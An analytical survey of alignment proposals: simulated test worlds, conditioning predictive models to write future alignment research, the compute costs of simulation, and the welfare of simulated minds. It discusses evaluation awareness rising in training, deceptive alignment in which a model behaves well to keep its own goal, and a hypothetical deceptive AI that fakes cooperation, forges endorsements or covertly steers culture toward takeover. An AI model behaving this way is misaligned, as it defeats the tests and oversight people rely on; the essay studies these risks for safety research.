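In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. These figures can't simply replace *r* in the formula above, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. It may also recognise a test without mentioning it, which makes awareness hard to measure from its writing. But a rise during training is a reason to doubt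 that a model's ignorance will last.

Even Cannell's simplest simbox would have this problem. A current language model playing a text adventure would recognize the genre and would probably guess that the dragon wasn't real. A language model describing the world to agents that knew less might also accidentally reveal a modern idea. The makers could train both models on text from before the computer age, but there would be much less of it, and much of it would be about divine judgement.

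Current models can think about simulations, as the Universal Alignment Test requires, but they lack the single goal that is supposed to make those thoughts useful. Without that goal, an AI that suspects it is in a simulation might be careful in case somebody is judging it, or careless because it thinks no real person can get hurt. Carelessness would be dangerous if the AI was actually in the real world. Test environments can also fail to keep a model away from the real world. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Agents raised in a world without computers would at least not know how to break into one.

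## Asking a predictive model what future researchers would write

Cannell wanted to keep AIs trained on the internet out of simboxes because of what they have already learned. Other writers have proposed using that knowledge. They would give a predictive model the opening of a document from an imagined world, such as a textbook by researchers who had centuries to work on alignment, and the model would predict the rest.

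### A textbook from the year 4000

In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) assumes a model that stays accurate whatever situation its makers describe. In his main example, governments ban research on more capable machine learning, control every chip with more than 10,000 transistors, and spend 2% of GDP on alignment from the year 2000 to the year 4000. Researchers then publish a textbook with proofs that its methods work, and other people spend a century checking it. The makers give the model a prompt that ends where the textbook begins.

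This is close to the plan for a simulated ancient Earth, except that a learned model predicts the result instead of a simulation computing the physics. The makers could ask for several textbooks from slightly different histories, compare them, and run the proofs through their own checkers. Jermyn thinks this would probably catch any obvious failures.

He also considers a simpler prompt, an interview with a brilliant alignment researcher called Alice. The model might continue it as a capable and helpful Alice, as an overconfident one who happened to pass the makers' tests, or as an AI that pretends to cooperate until it can take over. The makers can make the overconfident Alice less likely by stating that she has solved 47 open problems and that others have confirmed the solutions. They can then ask her for some of the proofs.

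The deceptive Alice is harder to exclude. Jermyn suggests describing a world with a tempting opportunity, such as a desperate country that promises its weapons and factories to any superhuman AI that helps destroy its enemy. The makers would then ask the model what people in that world observe next. This would expose an Alice who accepts the offer. But one who spends a million years steering human culture towards making paperclips, so gently that people think it was their own idea, would pass the test, a problem Jermyn calls unavoidable.

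### How conditioning works

Giving a model such a start is called conditioning. In principle, the model begins with a probability for every possible world and adjusts it according to how well the world fits the makers' description. For a world *w* and a description *o*,

P(*w* | *o*) = P(*w*) × P(*o* | *w*) / Σ P(*w*′) × P(*o* | *w*′), summed over all worlds *w*′.

P(*w*) is the probability of world *w* before the makers say anything, and P(*o* | *w*) is the probability that the description *o* would appear in that world. A real model doesn't list worlds like this, but a good one should write roughly the same text as a model that did.

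*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) explains why this might be safer than giving an AI a goal. A conditioned model describes a likely world that meets the request, not the world that meets it most fully. If the makers ask for a lot of paperclips, the model will describe somebody buying them from a shop, since that is far more likely than an AI turning planets into paperclips.

The makers can condition the model only on things that somebody could observe. They can give it a newspaper report that a laboratory has solved alignment, but the same report could appear in a world where the laboratory is mistaken or where an AI has deceived it.

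*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), the longest treatment of the idea, includes a small demonstration with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model of the time. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model began by writing that no single solution exists. When the prompt also described the document as a technical report from ARC, Christiano's research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The extra words changed the kind of document the model predicted, but that doesn't mean the model had a solution.

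### When a deceptive AI is the likelier author

In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by humans. By 2022, it was probably played by a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in other kinds of work, so that asking a predictive model for something very good would amount to asking for something made by an AI. In a mild case they had already seen, GPT-3.5 ended a short article about the future of AI by stating that the author was "an AI writer", although fine-tuning may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

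This matters most when the AI in the predicted world is hostile. To use invented numbers, suppose the model gives people a 0.1% chance of solving alignment by next year. It also gives a 1% chance that a deceptive AI exists and would publish a fake solution. If both would produce the same convincing paper, the share of predictions that come from the AI is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91, or about 91%.

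The makers would probably read a paper that the model expects a deceptive AI to write, even though such an AI was very unlikely to exist. The danger depends on how likely people are to do the work themselves:

| Chance that people produce the paper without a deceptive AI | Share of predictions that come from the AI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

Adding evidence of quality to the prompt can make things worse. If the makers specify that ten famous researchers have endorsed the solution, and a real solution would get those endorsements half the time, the chance of a human-written solution with the endorsements falls to 0.05%. The chance of an AI-written one stays the same if the AI can fake the endorsements, so its share of the total probability rises to about 95%.

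The model could write something harmful even if no malign superintelligence exists in our world, as long as the model assigns some probability to one existing. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and nobody should take that researcher's advice on alignment.

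An AI that had taken over a predicted world might fake research to influence other worlds, as a hostile AGI on the simulated ancient Earth might. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen et al., 2022) bases its calculations on the worst case, in which such an AI can match any description the makers choose.

The problem could also make the method pointless, because the more likely misaligned AI is in the future, the more people need predictions of that future and the more dangerous those predictions are. The makers therefore have to ask about worlds safer than their own without making the description so unlikely that an AI becomes the best explanation for it.

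### Asking for less

The simplest remedy is to ask for human work from a near and likely future. According to the table, a paper that people had an even chance of writing anyway carries only a 2% risk. The makers could ask for the next year of a research group's output, or for the work of one researcher who always slept well and was in a good mood. Hubinger and colleagues think even a long run of somebody's best days could help a great deal. They suggest trying less and less likely prompts and stopping once the results no longer improve, since even less likely prompts would add danger without producing better work.

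The drawback is that the makers get little they couldn't have had by waiting. The hope is to reach roughly what the most capable group of people could do in perhaps five years, but not what only an AI could do. Everyone with access to the model would also have to limit their questions in the same way. A team member who asked about stock prices in the year they retire could get an answer written by a future AI.

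To give the predicted researchers more time, the makers can describe events that would delay AI, such as a disaster that destroys the factories that make advanced chips, or even a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. Lucassen and colleagues point out that people in the predicted world only have to write a solution down, not put it into practice, so events that would be terrible to bring about in our world might still make a good prompt.

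But a future disaster can't remove an AI that already exists. If the model gives a 0.5% chance to the war and a 1% chance to a deceptive AI that already exists and would fake reports of a war, then given such reports, two thirds of its predictions would come from cases where the AI faked them. This is true even before the makers ask for any research. They could train the model only on old data and set the question in the past, when such an AI was less likely, but they would lose much of the available text. If they trained it on everything and described a nuclear war in 2020, its training data would show that no such war took place, so it might treat the description as fiction.

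The makers could also try to remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping that the model would learn never to predict an AI author. But some of that text would probably remain, and a hostile AI in the predicted world could persuade a person to write what it wanted.

The makers also can't build up long projects as QACI does, by passing each answer into the next question. If they told the model that five years of future research had suddenly appeared today, it would assign a high probability to an AI having been involved. They can run many short predictions side by side, but the total risk grows with each run. If each of 100 runs has an independent 1% chance of coming from a deceptive AI, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The total risk stays at 1% only if all the runs share the same uncertainty, for example because the model's predictions already reflect whether such AIs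 are likely and only its makers are unsure.

### When the gamble is worth taking

Lucassen and colleagues compare asking a model about a plan with carrying out the plan in reality. Let *c* be the chance that the plan works, and *n* the probability the model gives to a world without a manipulative AI before the makers describe anything. They assume that our own world contains no such AI. The chance that a prediction of success comes from people is then

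*nc* / (*nc* + 1 − *n*).

This is greater than *c* when *c* < 2 − 1/*n*. If *n* is 0.6, asking the model is better for any plan with less than a one in three chance of working. If *n* is 0.5 or lower, asking is never better. If *n* is 0.99, asking is better for almost every plan, including the one that gave the 91% figure. A prediction of that paper has a 9% chance of being written by people, compared with the 0.1% chance that people will write the paper by next year.

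The comparison treats both kinds of failure as equally bad, which makes sense if the makers are about to run out of time and any failure means catastrophe. But if makers who fail to solve alignment by next year can simply try again, a 91% chance of receiving a hostile design is much worse than a 99.9% chance of receiving nothing. For this case, the authors say that with the same 1% chance of a manipulative AI, makers who would otherwise have an even chance of success should never describe anything less likely than about 1%.

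All of these figures are the model's probabilities, which its makers may not know. If the model had learned enough about politics to assign a particular war a probability near zero, its makers might choose that war, believing it to be a mild assumption, and accidentally make a deceptive AI the best explanation.

### Predictions about the predictor

A language model writes its answer a little at a time, and each piece becomes part of the text it continues. The model may infer that it wrote the earlier pieces, and it then has to predict its own output. Any continuation is a perfect prediction if the model is certain to write it, whether it is a proof or a shopping list.

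Hubinger and colleagues think such recognition is likely because many things, like the factors of a large number, are easier to check than to produce. If a predicted news report had to include the factors of a number that the model couldn't factor, the model would have to fill in wrong ones. It could then check them and detect that the report wasn't real.

They want a model that continues every text as if it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it. They don't know whether ordinary training produces this behavior, but they expect companies to work on the problem, since nobody can sell a model that only predicts itself. The remedy therefore takes the makers little extra work, but they have to rely on behavior they can't easily inspect.

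A prediction can also change what it describes. Suppose that a forecast of falling share prices comes true 95% of the time because it makes investors sell, while a forecast of rising prices comes true 70% of the time. A model that picks the forecast most likely to be accurate will predict the fall and help to cause it. A powerful model would have the same incentive to favour predictable worlds in general, and living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People might refuse to act on a horrible forecast, but the model would then have an incentive to find predictable futures that only seemed good.

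One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody read the prediction. People could commit to ignoring the model whenever a random number took a certain value, then ask it about that case, so that being ignored would be an ordinary chance event. But the model might attribute the number to tampering by a deceptive AI, and people in the predicted world might act on forecasts from other models that had predicted this one's output. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should contain no powerful AI at all. This is stricter than excluding only hostile AI, so it requires describing a less likely world, which brings back the first problem.

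*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* discusses the remedy of scoring the model during training only on existing text that its predictions can't affect. The makers would then have to give up training on people's reactions to its answers, and the model might poorly predict a future in which everyone uses it. In preliminary tests, GPT-3 seemed only to guess how people would react to its output, which is much less worrying than searching for self-fulfilling predictions.

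Conditioning offers no protection if the model treats its data as coming from a simulation run by a hostile AI, because that AI could put any description into its simulation. The hostile programs in QACI pose the same kind of danger. Hubinger and colleagues want a model that predicts only what particular physical sources, such as real websites and cameras, will show. To be confident that they had one, they would need tools for reading the model's internal workings.

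### Whether the model simulates anything

A commenter on Jermyn's post doubted that a model asked for the textbook would simulate the 2,000 years before it. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. A detailed simulation of a planet would also take far more computation than anyone would allow for one answer. If the long history in the prompt only made the model's output more imaginative, the commenter couldn't see why including it would be safer than asking for the textbook directly.

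Jermyn replied that he used "simulation" loosely. The model would need to know in detail how people think, along with basic facts such as that human bodies are fragile, but it wouldn't have to track individual cells. He also said that asking the model a question directly might not produce a true answer, because the model only predicts what comes next.

His reply addresses the resources a full simulation would need, but it leaves the value of the 2,000 years uncertain. Researchers learn from failed attempts, and a model that skips those attempts needs another source of the lessons they would have provided. AlphaFold could learn a shortcut because its makers trained it on many thousands of known protein structures. Nobody has a similar collection of solved alignment problems, so the model might learn only how to write a textbook that looks convincing.

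Asking for work from the near future also helps here. A paper that a group will finish in six months depends on fewer unseen steps, and the makers can later compare the prediction with the real paper. The model could also write out its reasoning step by step, which gives it more computation. But Hubinger and colleagues would want every step to be a prediction of human reasoning. That might waste much of the model's ability, since the best way to divide up a problem may be different for an AI than for a person.

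Current models may not be predicting the future at all when they produce text with a future date. Hubinger and colleagues showed a version of GPT-3.5 excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. It often accepted an excerpt dated before 2022 and rejected the same excerpt with a later date, although it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when the date was 2100. They suspect that the model treats text from the future as fiction. Makers could train a model on text in chronological order, so that it always learned to predict later text, or label each text with its date and web address. The labels would help only if they were reliable, so the makers would have to keep false ones out of the training data.

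### Why prediction might be the easiest goal to train

Hubinger and colleagues accept these difficulties because they think other kinds of AI are harder to train safely. Their main fear is deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires some goal of its own, realises it is being trained, and behaves well so that training won't change that goal. They claim that training a predictive model poses the easiest version of this problem they know of.

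Part of the reason is that accurate prediction is a simple goal. Training penalises a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.22 if the model gave that text 80% and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. Any capable model needs a detailed picture of the world, and aiming for a low penalty takes little information beyond that. A goal such as "satisfy human preferences" takes much more information to specify, so training might find a simpler hostile goal first. Training also scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't reward a model for sacrificing accuracy now to gain something later. Knowing that it is an AI in training also helps a model only slightly in predicting most text.

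The same paper gives reasons for caution. The prediction goal is less simple because it has to include a description of where the text comes from. A model that predicts people well must contain some machinery for long-term planning, because people plan, and later training might redirect that machinery toward the model's own goals. If a deceptive model emerged, it would have unusual freedom in what it predicts, since nobody can check a prediction about a world that doesn't exist.

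Hudson, who worked on the 2023 paper, defended the approach in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024), after most of the 2023 paper's authors had moved on to other work. Hudson doesn't think the approach depends on imaginary worlds. A person could propose a policy, ask the model what would follow, and judge the result themselves. The model would be useful as soon as it predicted better than people do. To deal with self-fulfilling predictions, Hudson would ask for a separate prediction for each way people might respond, but says this creates new problems.

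Hudson also admits that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent by adding software that proposes actions, uses the model to predict their consequences and picks the best one. The laboratory with the strongest predictive model would therefore have to choose not to do this, and Hudson thinks the largest risk may be that it fails to make that choice.

A critic in the comments found the safety proposal "extremely dubious" because its advantage depends on knowing exactly which situation a prompt makes the model predict, which is hard. If the makers instead keep changing the prompt until the results look good, they are selecting for results that look good, as in ordinary training on human ratings. The critic also thought models would probably have to understand that they are AIs, and might then stop predicting people or write as badly as an early AI.

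The critic also objected that relying only on careful conditioning could delay safety research. If a model with ordinary further training could speed up that research tenfold, developers who used only careful conditioning might have to wait for a much larger and more dangerous model to get the same help. Hudson agreed with most of this as a description of the models of 2024, but expected companies to build the larger models anyway, in which case somebody should prepare for the problems they bring. That is a good reason to study predictive models, but it doesn't show that developers should rely on one for their alignment research. Another commenter wrote that a pure predictor imitating a deceptive AI, one of the main risks discussed in the paper, was still a huge problem.

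### From predicting researchers to training agents

Companies don't usually release a model that has learned only to predict text. They train it further by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward, for example from a system that has learned how people rate answers. Whether the result is still a predictor depends partly on how this is done. In theory, if the training also penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions, it ends up with

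P_new(*x*) ∝ P_old(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*) / β),

where *r*(*x*) is the reward for the output *x* and β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as conditioning, with the reward taking the place of the makers' description. An output whose reward is higher by 3β becomes about 20 times as likely relative to another. With a weak penalty, the training amounts to a demand for the highest reward, however unlikely the output was at first. On this view, the calculation about deceptive authors applies to reinforcement learning too.

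Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible but uncertain that real training works this way. They noted that trained models often settle on a few successful kinds of answer and neglect equally good ones, which shouldn't happen if the formula held exactly. They also warned that if training produces an agent with its own aims, a careful description of a safe world gives no reason to expect safe behaviour.

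That warning matters more now than in 2023. Companies now train their leading systems much further by reinforcement learning, and these systems act as agents that carry out long tasks with tools. This training can reward a system for finishing a task whether or not it does what any particular person would have done. Such a system may still be able to imitate a researcher from a peaceful future, but its makers have less reason to treat everything it writes as a prediction.

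Developers can also have an AI do alignment research instead of predicting what future researchers would write. In 2024, Hudson described this as the plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which wanted to align a roughly human-level AI and have it produce further research. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* had suggested more modest help from AI, such as criticising proposals or expanding a draft.

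An AI that works this way resembles a simulated world only slightly. It has learned from human writing, and people still have to judge the research it produces. But it works in our world, so its experiments produce real measurements, while the results in a predicted paper are only the model's guess at what an experiment would have shown. Developers can also give an agent a task without describing an unlikely history, so asking for good work doesn't make a deceptive author more likely. They know that the author is an AI and have to decide whether they can trust it, a problem close to Yudkowsky's original objection to oracles.

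The agent has only as much time and computing power as its developers give it, not extra centuries on a planet without competitors. But the developers can record what it does and repeat its experiments. This should help most with questions that experiments can settle, such as whether a training method makes a model more honest on a given test. It helps much less with judging an argument that a design will stay safe once it is more capable than the people checking it.

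## What the simulation would cost in computation and in harm to its inhabitants

A predictive model can describe 2,000 years of research without computing everything that happens in those years. If simulated people do the research, a computer has to work out at least what they think, and perhaps also what every rock and cloud around them does. The amount of computation depends mainly on how much of this detail the makers include.

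### A million minds for a million years

The author of the pebble world wanted a million orcs to live there for a million years. Their thinking alone would take

10⁶ orcs × 10⁶ years × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ operations,

where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition.

The estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that this is enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. His main method counts signals between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks each cell fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal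 gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

The true number could be well outside this range. Nobody can reliably measure how a cell in a living, active brain turns the signals it receives into the signals it sends, so nobody knows how much of its inner chemistry a model could leave out. An estimate based on one detailed model of a single cell is about 10²¹ operations per second for the whole brain, which would multiply the computation needed for the orcs by a million. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations per second.

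In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Running the orcs' minds would take some 60 million times as many. An H100, an Nvidia chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is Carlsmith's estimate for one brain. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. They would need about 67,000 years to run the orcs' minds.

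Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If this continued, the world's AI chips could finish the simulation in a year by about 2035. But they already draw more than 10 gigawatts, and 67,000 times as many chips at today's efficiency would draw over 30 times all the power humanity uses. Most of the growth would therefore have to come from more efficient chips.

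*What can go wrong with the following protocol for AI containment?* makes a similar estimate in its author's comments, assuming 10¹¹ brain cells that each fire 200 times a second and need 10 operations per firing. To finish the simulation in a year, the computer would have to do 2 × 10²⁶ operations a second. The author wrote 2 × 10²⁵ by mistake, which makes the required computer seem a hundred million times faster than the best one then planned for 2018, rather than a billion times faster. The author thought such a machine might exist within a century.

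Smaller simulations are much cheaper, and some of them are already within reach as far as arithmetic goes:

| Whose thinking the computer works out | Operations at 10¹⁵ per second | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher for 5,200 weeks | 3 × 10²⁴ | Less than 1% |
| 500 settlers for 40 years | 6 × 10²⁶ | About the same |
| 1,000 simbox agents for 30 years | 9 × 10²⁶ | Twice as much |
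| A million orcs for a million years | 3 × 10³⁴ | 60 million times as much |

Nobody can run the settlers for forty years because nobody can copy a brain or write the software for one. The simbox agents don't have to be copies of anybody, so running them requires only the software.

The simulated agents would also need a lot of memory. Cannell estimates in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* that a mind takes up about 10 terabytes, nearly a thousand times what a single chip could hold in 2022. A cluster of 1,000 chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, but only if the agents shared most of their skills and memories. Cannell would put near-copies into separate worlds so they never met, and suggests that experiences from one world could reach the copies in another as dreams. Sharing saves money but weakens the test, because a hundred agents with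 mostly the same memories provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

### What the surroundings add

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimated the computation needed to simulate all of human history. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and gave the result as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The correct product is about ten times larger, 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷. The difference hardly affects his argument, since he cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could do 10⁴² operations per second. Even using the largest figure, that computer would finish the simulation in 15 millionths of a second.

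These totals cover only brains. Bostrom thinks simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because the simulator only has to keep people from noticing anything odd. It can leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. If a person notices a mistake, the makers can edit that person's brain or go back a few seconds and try again.

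These shortcuts are good enough to fool people, but they could ruin research. If the simulator generates an experiment's result on demand, researchers can't learn anything from it about our world that wasn't already in the simulator's rules. Researchers may also reach different conclusions if the makers have edited their memories. Mathematicians could still do useful work in such a world, but chemists mostly couldn't.

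Bostrom makes an exception for computers, which the simulator may have to reproduce down to their logic elements because people can check the results. In 2003 he considered the computation this would take negligible, but noted that it might one day exceed what the brains require. The world's AI chips in January 2026 matched about 15 million brains in computing power, or 0.2% of the people alive. At 3.3-fold growth a year, they would match all 8 billion in a little over five years. So a simulated civilisation close to building an AGI could quickly come to need far more computation. Bostrom mentions that simulators might shut a world down at around this point to save computing power, which would be just before the settlers on the simulated Earth had anything to send.

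*Simulation Inferences*, an essay on Bostrom's argument, shows how quickly the computation a simulation needs grows with its accuracy. Its example is emulators, programs that make a modern computer behave like an old games console. An early emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System ran on a 25-megahertz processor, but was somewhat inaccurate and needed changes to the games. A much more accurate one uses 1,600 megahertz. A version of the 1972 game Pong that reproduces every transistor manages at most ten frames a second on a 3,000-megahertz processor. The makers of a test world for AI designs could not check it the way players can check an emulator, by seeing whether a game works.

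The same problem arises inside the brain. Carlsmith's figure is for a system that can do what people do, which needn't think like any particular person. Estimates of how much a person remembers range from a few hundred megabytes, based on memory tests, to more than a terabyte, based on counting synapses. The makers can get most of these memories wrong if they only want clever orcs, but not if they want to reproduce a particular person, such as Nate Soares.

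### Exact physics

The computer in the ancient-Earth plan has to simulate every particle, which takes much more computation than simulating only minds. Suppose it ignores quantum physics and treats atoms as tiny balls. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and following their vibrations takes about 10¹⁵ steps per simulated second. Even with only one operation per atom per step, each simulated second takes 10⁶⁵ operations. Bostrom's planet-sized computer would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ years to simulate that second, over 200,000 times the age of the universe.

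The laws of physics allow faster computers. Bostrom cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who started from the rule that a system with energy *E* can pass through at most

2*E* / (π*ħ*)

distinct states per second, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. One kilogram of matter contains an energy of *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so a one-kilogram computer can't exceed about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd also worked out that it could store about 10³¹ bits. At that speed, it would run the orcs' minds for a million years in less than 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, but would spend six million years on one second of the ball-and-atom Earth. It would take 10¹⁹ of these computers to store even one bit per atom, although that many could finish the second almost at once. To reach the limit, a computer would have to use all the energy in its own mass for computing, and nobody knows how to build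 anything like that.

Quantum physics makes the problem far harder for an ordinary computer. A particle with two possible states, up and down, takes two numbers to describe. Two such particles take four, one each for up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down, because a quantum system can be in a mixture of all four at once. Each extra particle doubles the count, so *N* particles take 2^*N* numbers, and 300 particles take 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Simulation Inferences* puts the number of particles in the observable universe at about 10⁸⁶. Even if each of them could store one number, describing 300 particles in full would take about 20,000 times as many, and a drop of water contains more than 10²¹ molecules.

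Some quantum systems have a regular structure that allows a much shorter description. A quantum computer could also represent 300 two-state particles with 300 of its own, plus more to correct errors. But a quantum computer that represented the whole Earth in this way would need roughly as many parts as the Earth has.

The approximations physicists use to study real materials can be badly wrong. One simple, popular method is often off by a factor of two on a semiconductor's band gap, which sets the colour of an LED. If the settlers' world ran on that method, their chips would follow different rules from ours, and what they learned about building chips would apply to their physics rather than ours. They could still send us mathematics or programs, which don't depend on what a chip is made of.

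### A computer inside the world it simulates

No computer in our universe could simulate the whole universe exactly. *Simulation Inferences* argues informally that a simulator must contain more than the thing it simulates. If the computer has *N* bits of memory and the rest of the universe holds another *M* bits, the universe has 2^(*N*+*M*) possible states. The computer has only 2^*N*, too few to represent each state of the universe differently.

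Compression can reduce the computation needed if the simulated universe is repetitive. Hashlife, a program for Conway's Game of Life, stores how patterns evolve and skips ahead when they recur, which can make it enormously faster. But no compression method shortens every possible state, and a world full of people doing original research is probably not very repetitive.

Simulating the universe faster than it happens also leads to a contradiction. If a computer could always predict everything an hour ahead, including its own behaviour, somebody could program it to predict at noon whether its screen will show a 0 or a 1 at one o'clock, and then to show the other digit. The prediction would then be wrong. Computers can predict part of the world, as they do in weather forecasting, but they can't always predict everything in a world that includes them.

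Hibbard's test system models a world that contains the test system itself. An exact model would therefore have to include a simulated laboratory with its own simulation of the world, which would include another laboratory, and so on. So at least this part of the model has to be inexact, although a candidate AI might take a strong interest in it. The ancient-Earth plan avoids this problem because its simulated world is a separate planet without the makers' computer on it.

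### Proposals that run no world

Christiano's 2012 goal, QACI and the formal-goal version of the ancient-Earth plan avoid these computational demands and harms because they only define a simulation and leave a real AI to estimate the result. Writing down a mathematical expression takes about the same effort whether it describes one researcher's week or a million years of civilisation.

Predictive models need little computation for a similar reason. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers performs roughly 2 × 10¹² operations for each fragment of a word it writes. A textbook of 250,000 fragments would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, as many as simulating one brain for eight minutes. This supports the commenter who doubted that a model asked for a textbook from the year 4000 would simulate the intervening 2,000 years.

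### Whether anybody is there

Simulations can harm their inhabitants only if the inhabitants can have experiences. Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in enough detail, for example synapse by synapse. He says this is widely accepted, though not beyond dispute. The assumption covers the settlers, who are copies of people, but it doesn't settle whether the orcs are conscious, because their neural networks match a human mind only in complexity.

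In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. An AI trying to understand human psychology might simulate a vast number of conscious people, experiment on them and delete them when it had learned enough. The human makers of the pebble world would do something similar on purpose. Mind crime could also happen under the proposals that don't involve running a simulated world. An AI with a formal goal might decide that the best way to estimate a researcher's answer was to simulate the researcher in detail, perhaps thousands of times.

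If the orcs lived for 50 years each, 20 billion of them would live and die in the pebble world. The author describes their lives, in the words of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, as "poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Their lives have to be hard because hunger is what makes the orcs factor numbers.

In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people owe some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and suggest one in a thousand as the threshold. The simulation's inhabitants would surely pass it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long, Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness. If it is reasonable to ask for this with chatbots, the case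 is much stronger for minds deliberately built to live as people do.

### Whether creating them wrongs them

The pebble world's author argues that creating the orcs would do them no harm. Few of us think we were harmed by being born into a universe where no god answers our prayers, because almost all of us would rather be alive than not, and the orcs would presumably feel the same.

This argument draws on the non-identity problem. If an action determines whether a person will exist, it is hard to say that it made them worse off, since they would not otherwise have existed. Bostrom makes a related point about simulating human history. The simulated people would suffer as our ancestors did, but most of us think it is good that the human race exists, so it isn't obvious that creating another one would be wrong.

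A commenter objected that the makers could give the orcs such a strong will to live that they would choose life even under torture. By the author's reasoning, torturing them would then be acceptable. The author accepted that the principle has repulsive consequences, including that it permits people to create beings whose lives we would consider horrific. The author also extended the principle, saying it is enough if the vast majority of the inhabitants prefer to exist. If 1% of the orcs wished they had never lived, that would be 200 million orcs. The commenter answered that a rule based on preferences permits anything once the makers can set the preferences.

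The objection seems right, and it also weakens the comparison with us. Evolution gave people a strong will to live because that will helped our ancestors have children, whether or not their lives were pleasant. Our wish to keep living is therefore weak evidence that our lives are good, and the orcs' wish would be even weaker evidence if their makers had chosen it. The commenter suggested imagining beings who don't care whether they exist and complain only when they suffer. That test depends on how the lives go, and the pebble world would probably fail it.

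The defence also covers only creating the orcs. Once an orc exists, the makers decide every year whether to let it go hungry, and it would be better off with more food. Parents can't excuse starving a child by pointing out that they gave it life. The makers are responsible for the hunger even if they fix the rules before anyone is born and never touch the world again, because they wrote the rule that makes food scarce and chose not to step in.

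The author wanted to finish each run in under a second partly so that nobody could respond to the inhabitants' pleas. Another commenter thought this was backwards, saying that people who think the experiment is right should be able to explain why nobody should interrupt it, even when somebody could. The makers could at least let a program watch for extreme suffering and stop the run, but this would give the inhabitants one more thing they could influence.

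The plan's secrecy rule forbids the makers from asking the settlers for permission before copying them into the simulated Earth. The copies would find themselves on an empty planet, with no way back to anyone they had left behind. If the makers restarted the settlers every forty years to keep their values from drifting, they would put the same people through this repeatedly. Dropping the secrecy rule would solve the problem for the settlers, but not for their descendants.

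### Saving the inhabitants

Stopping a simulation needn't kill anyone in it. If the makers save its final state and resume from there later, the inhabitants won't notice a gap. They lose their future only if nobody ever resumes the simulation.

Cannell therefore proposes storing every simbox agent "of moral worth" and reviving them when it is safe. Storing a 10-terabyte mind cost about $100 a year at 2022 prices, so storing a thousand would cost $100,000 a year, which any AI company could afford. He expects that running a mind will eventually take 10 watts, roughly what the human brain uses, and cost about $10 a year. At that price, running 100 billion minds would cost $1 trillion a year, around 1% of world economic output. Today's AI chips use nearly 700 watts to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would have to become about 70 times more efficient to reach 10 watts. Keeping ten million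 settlers alive in January 2026 would have taken two thirds of the world's supply of AI chips.

Companies have begun to do something a little like this with current AI. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the models it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists, citing the models' possible welfare as one reason. But neither Anthropic's promise nor Cannell's plan obliges anyone to run what is stored. Cannell thinks nobody will want to give resources to agents that care only about themselves, so the ones that failed the test might stay in storage forever because of how their makers designed them.

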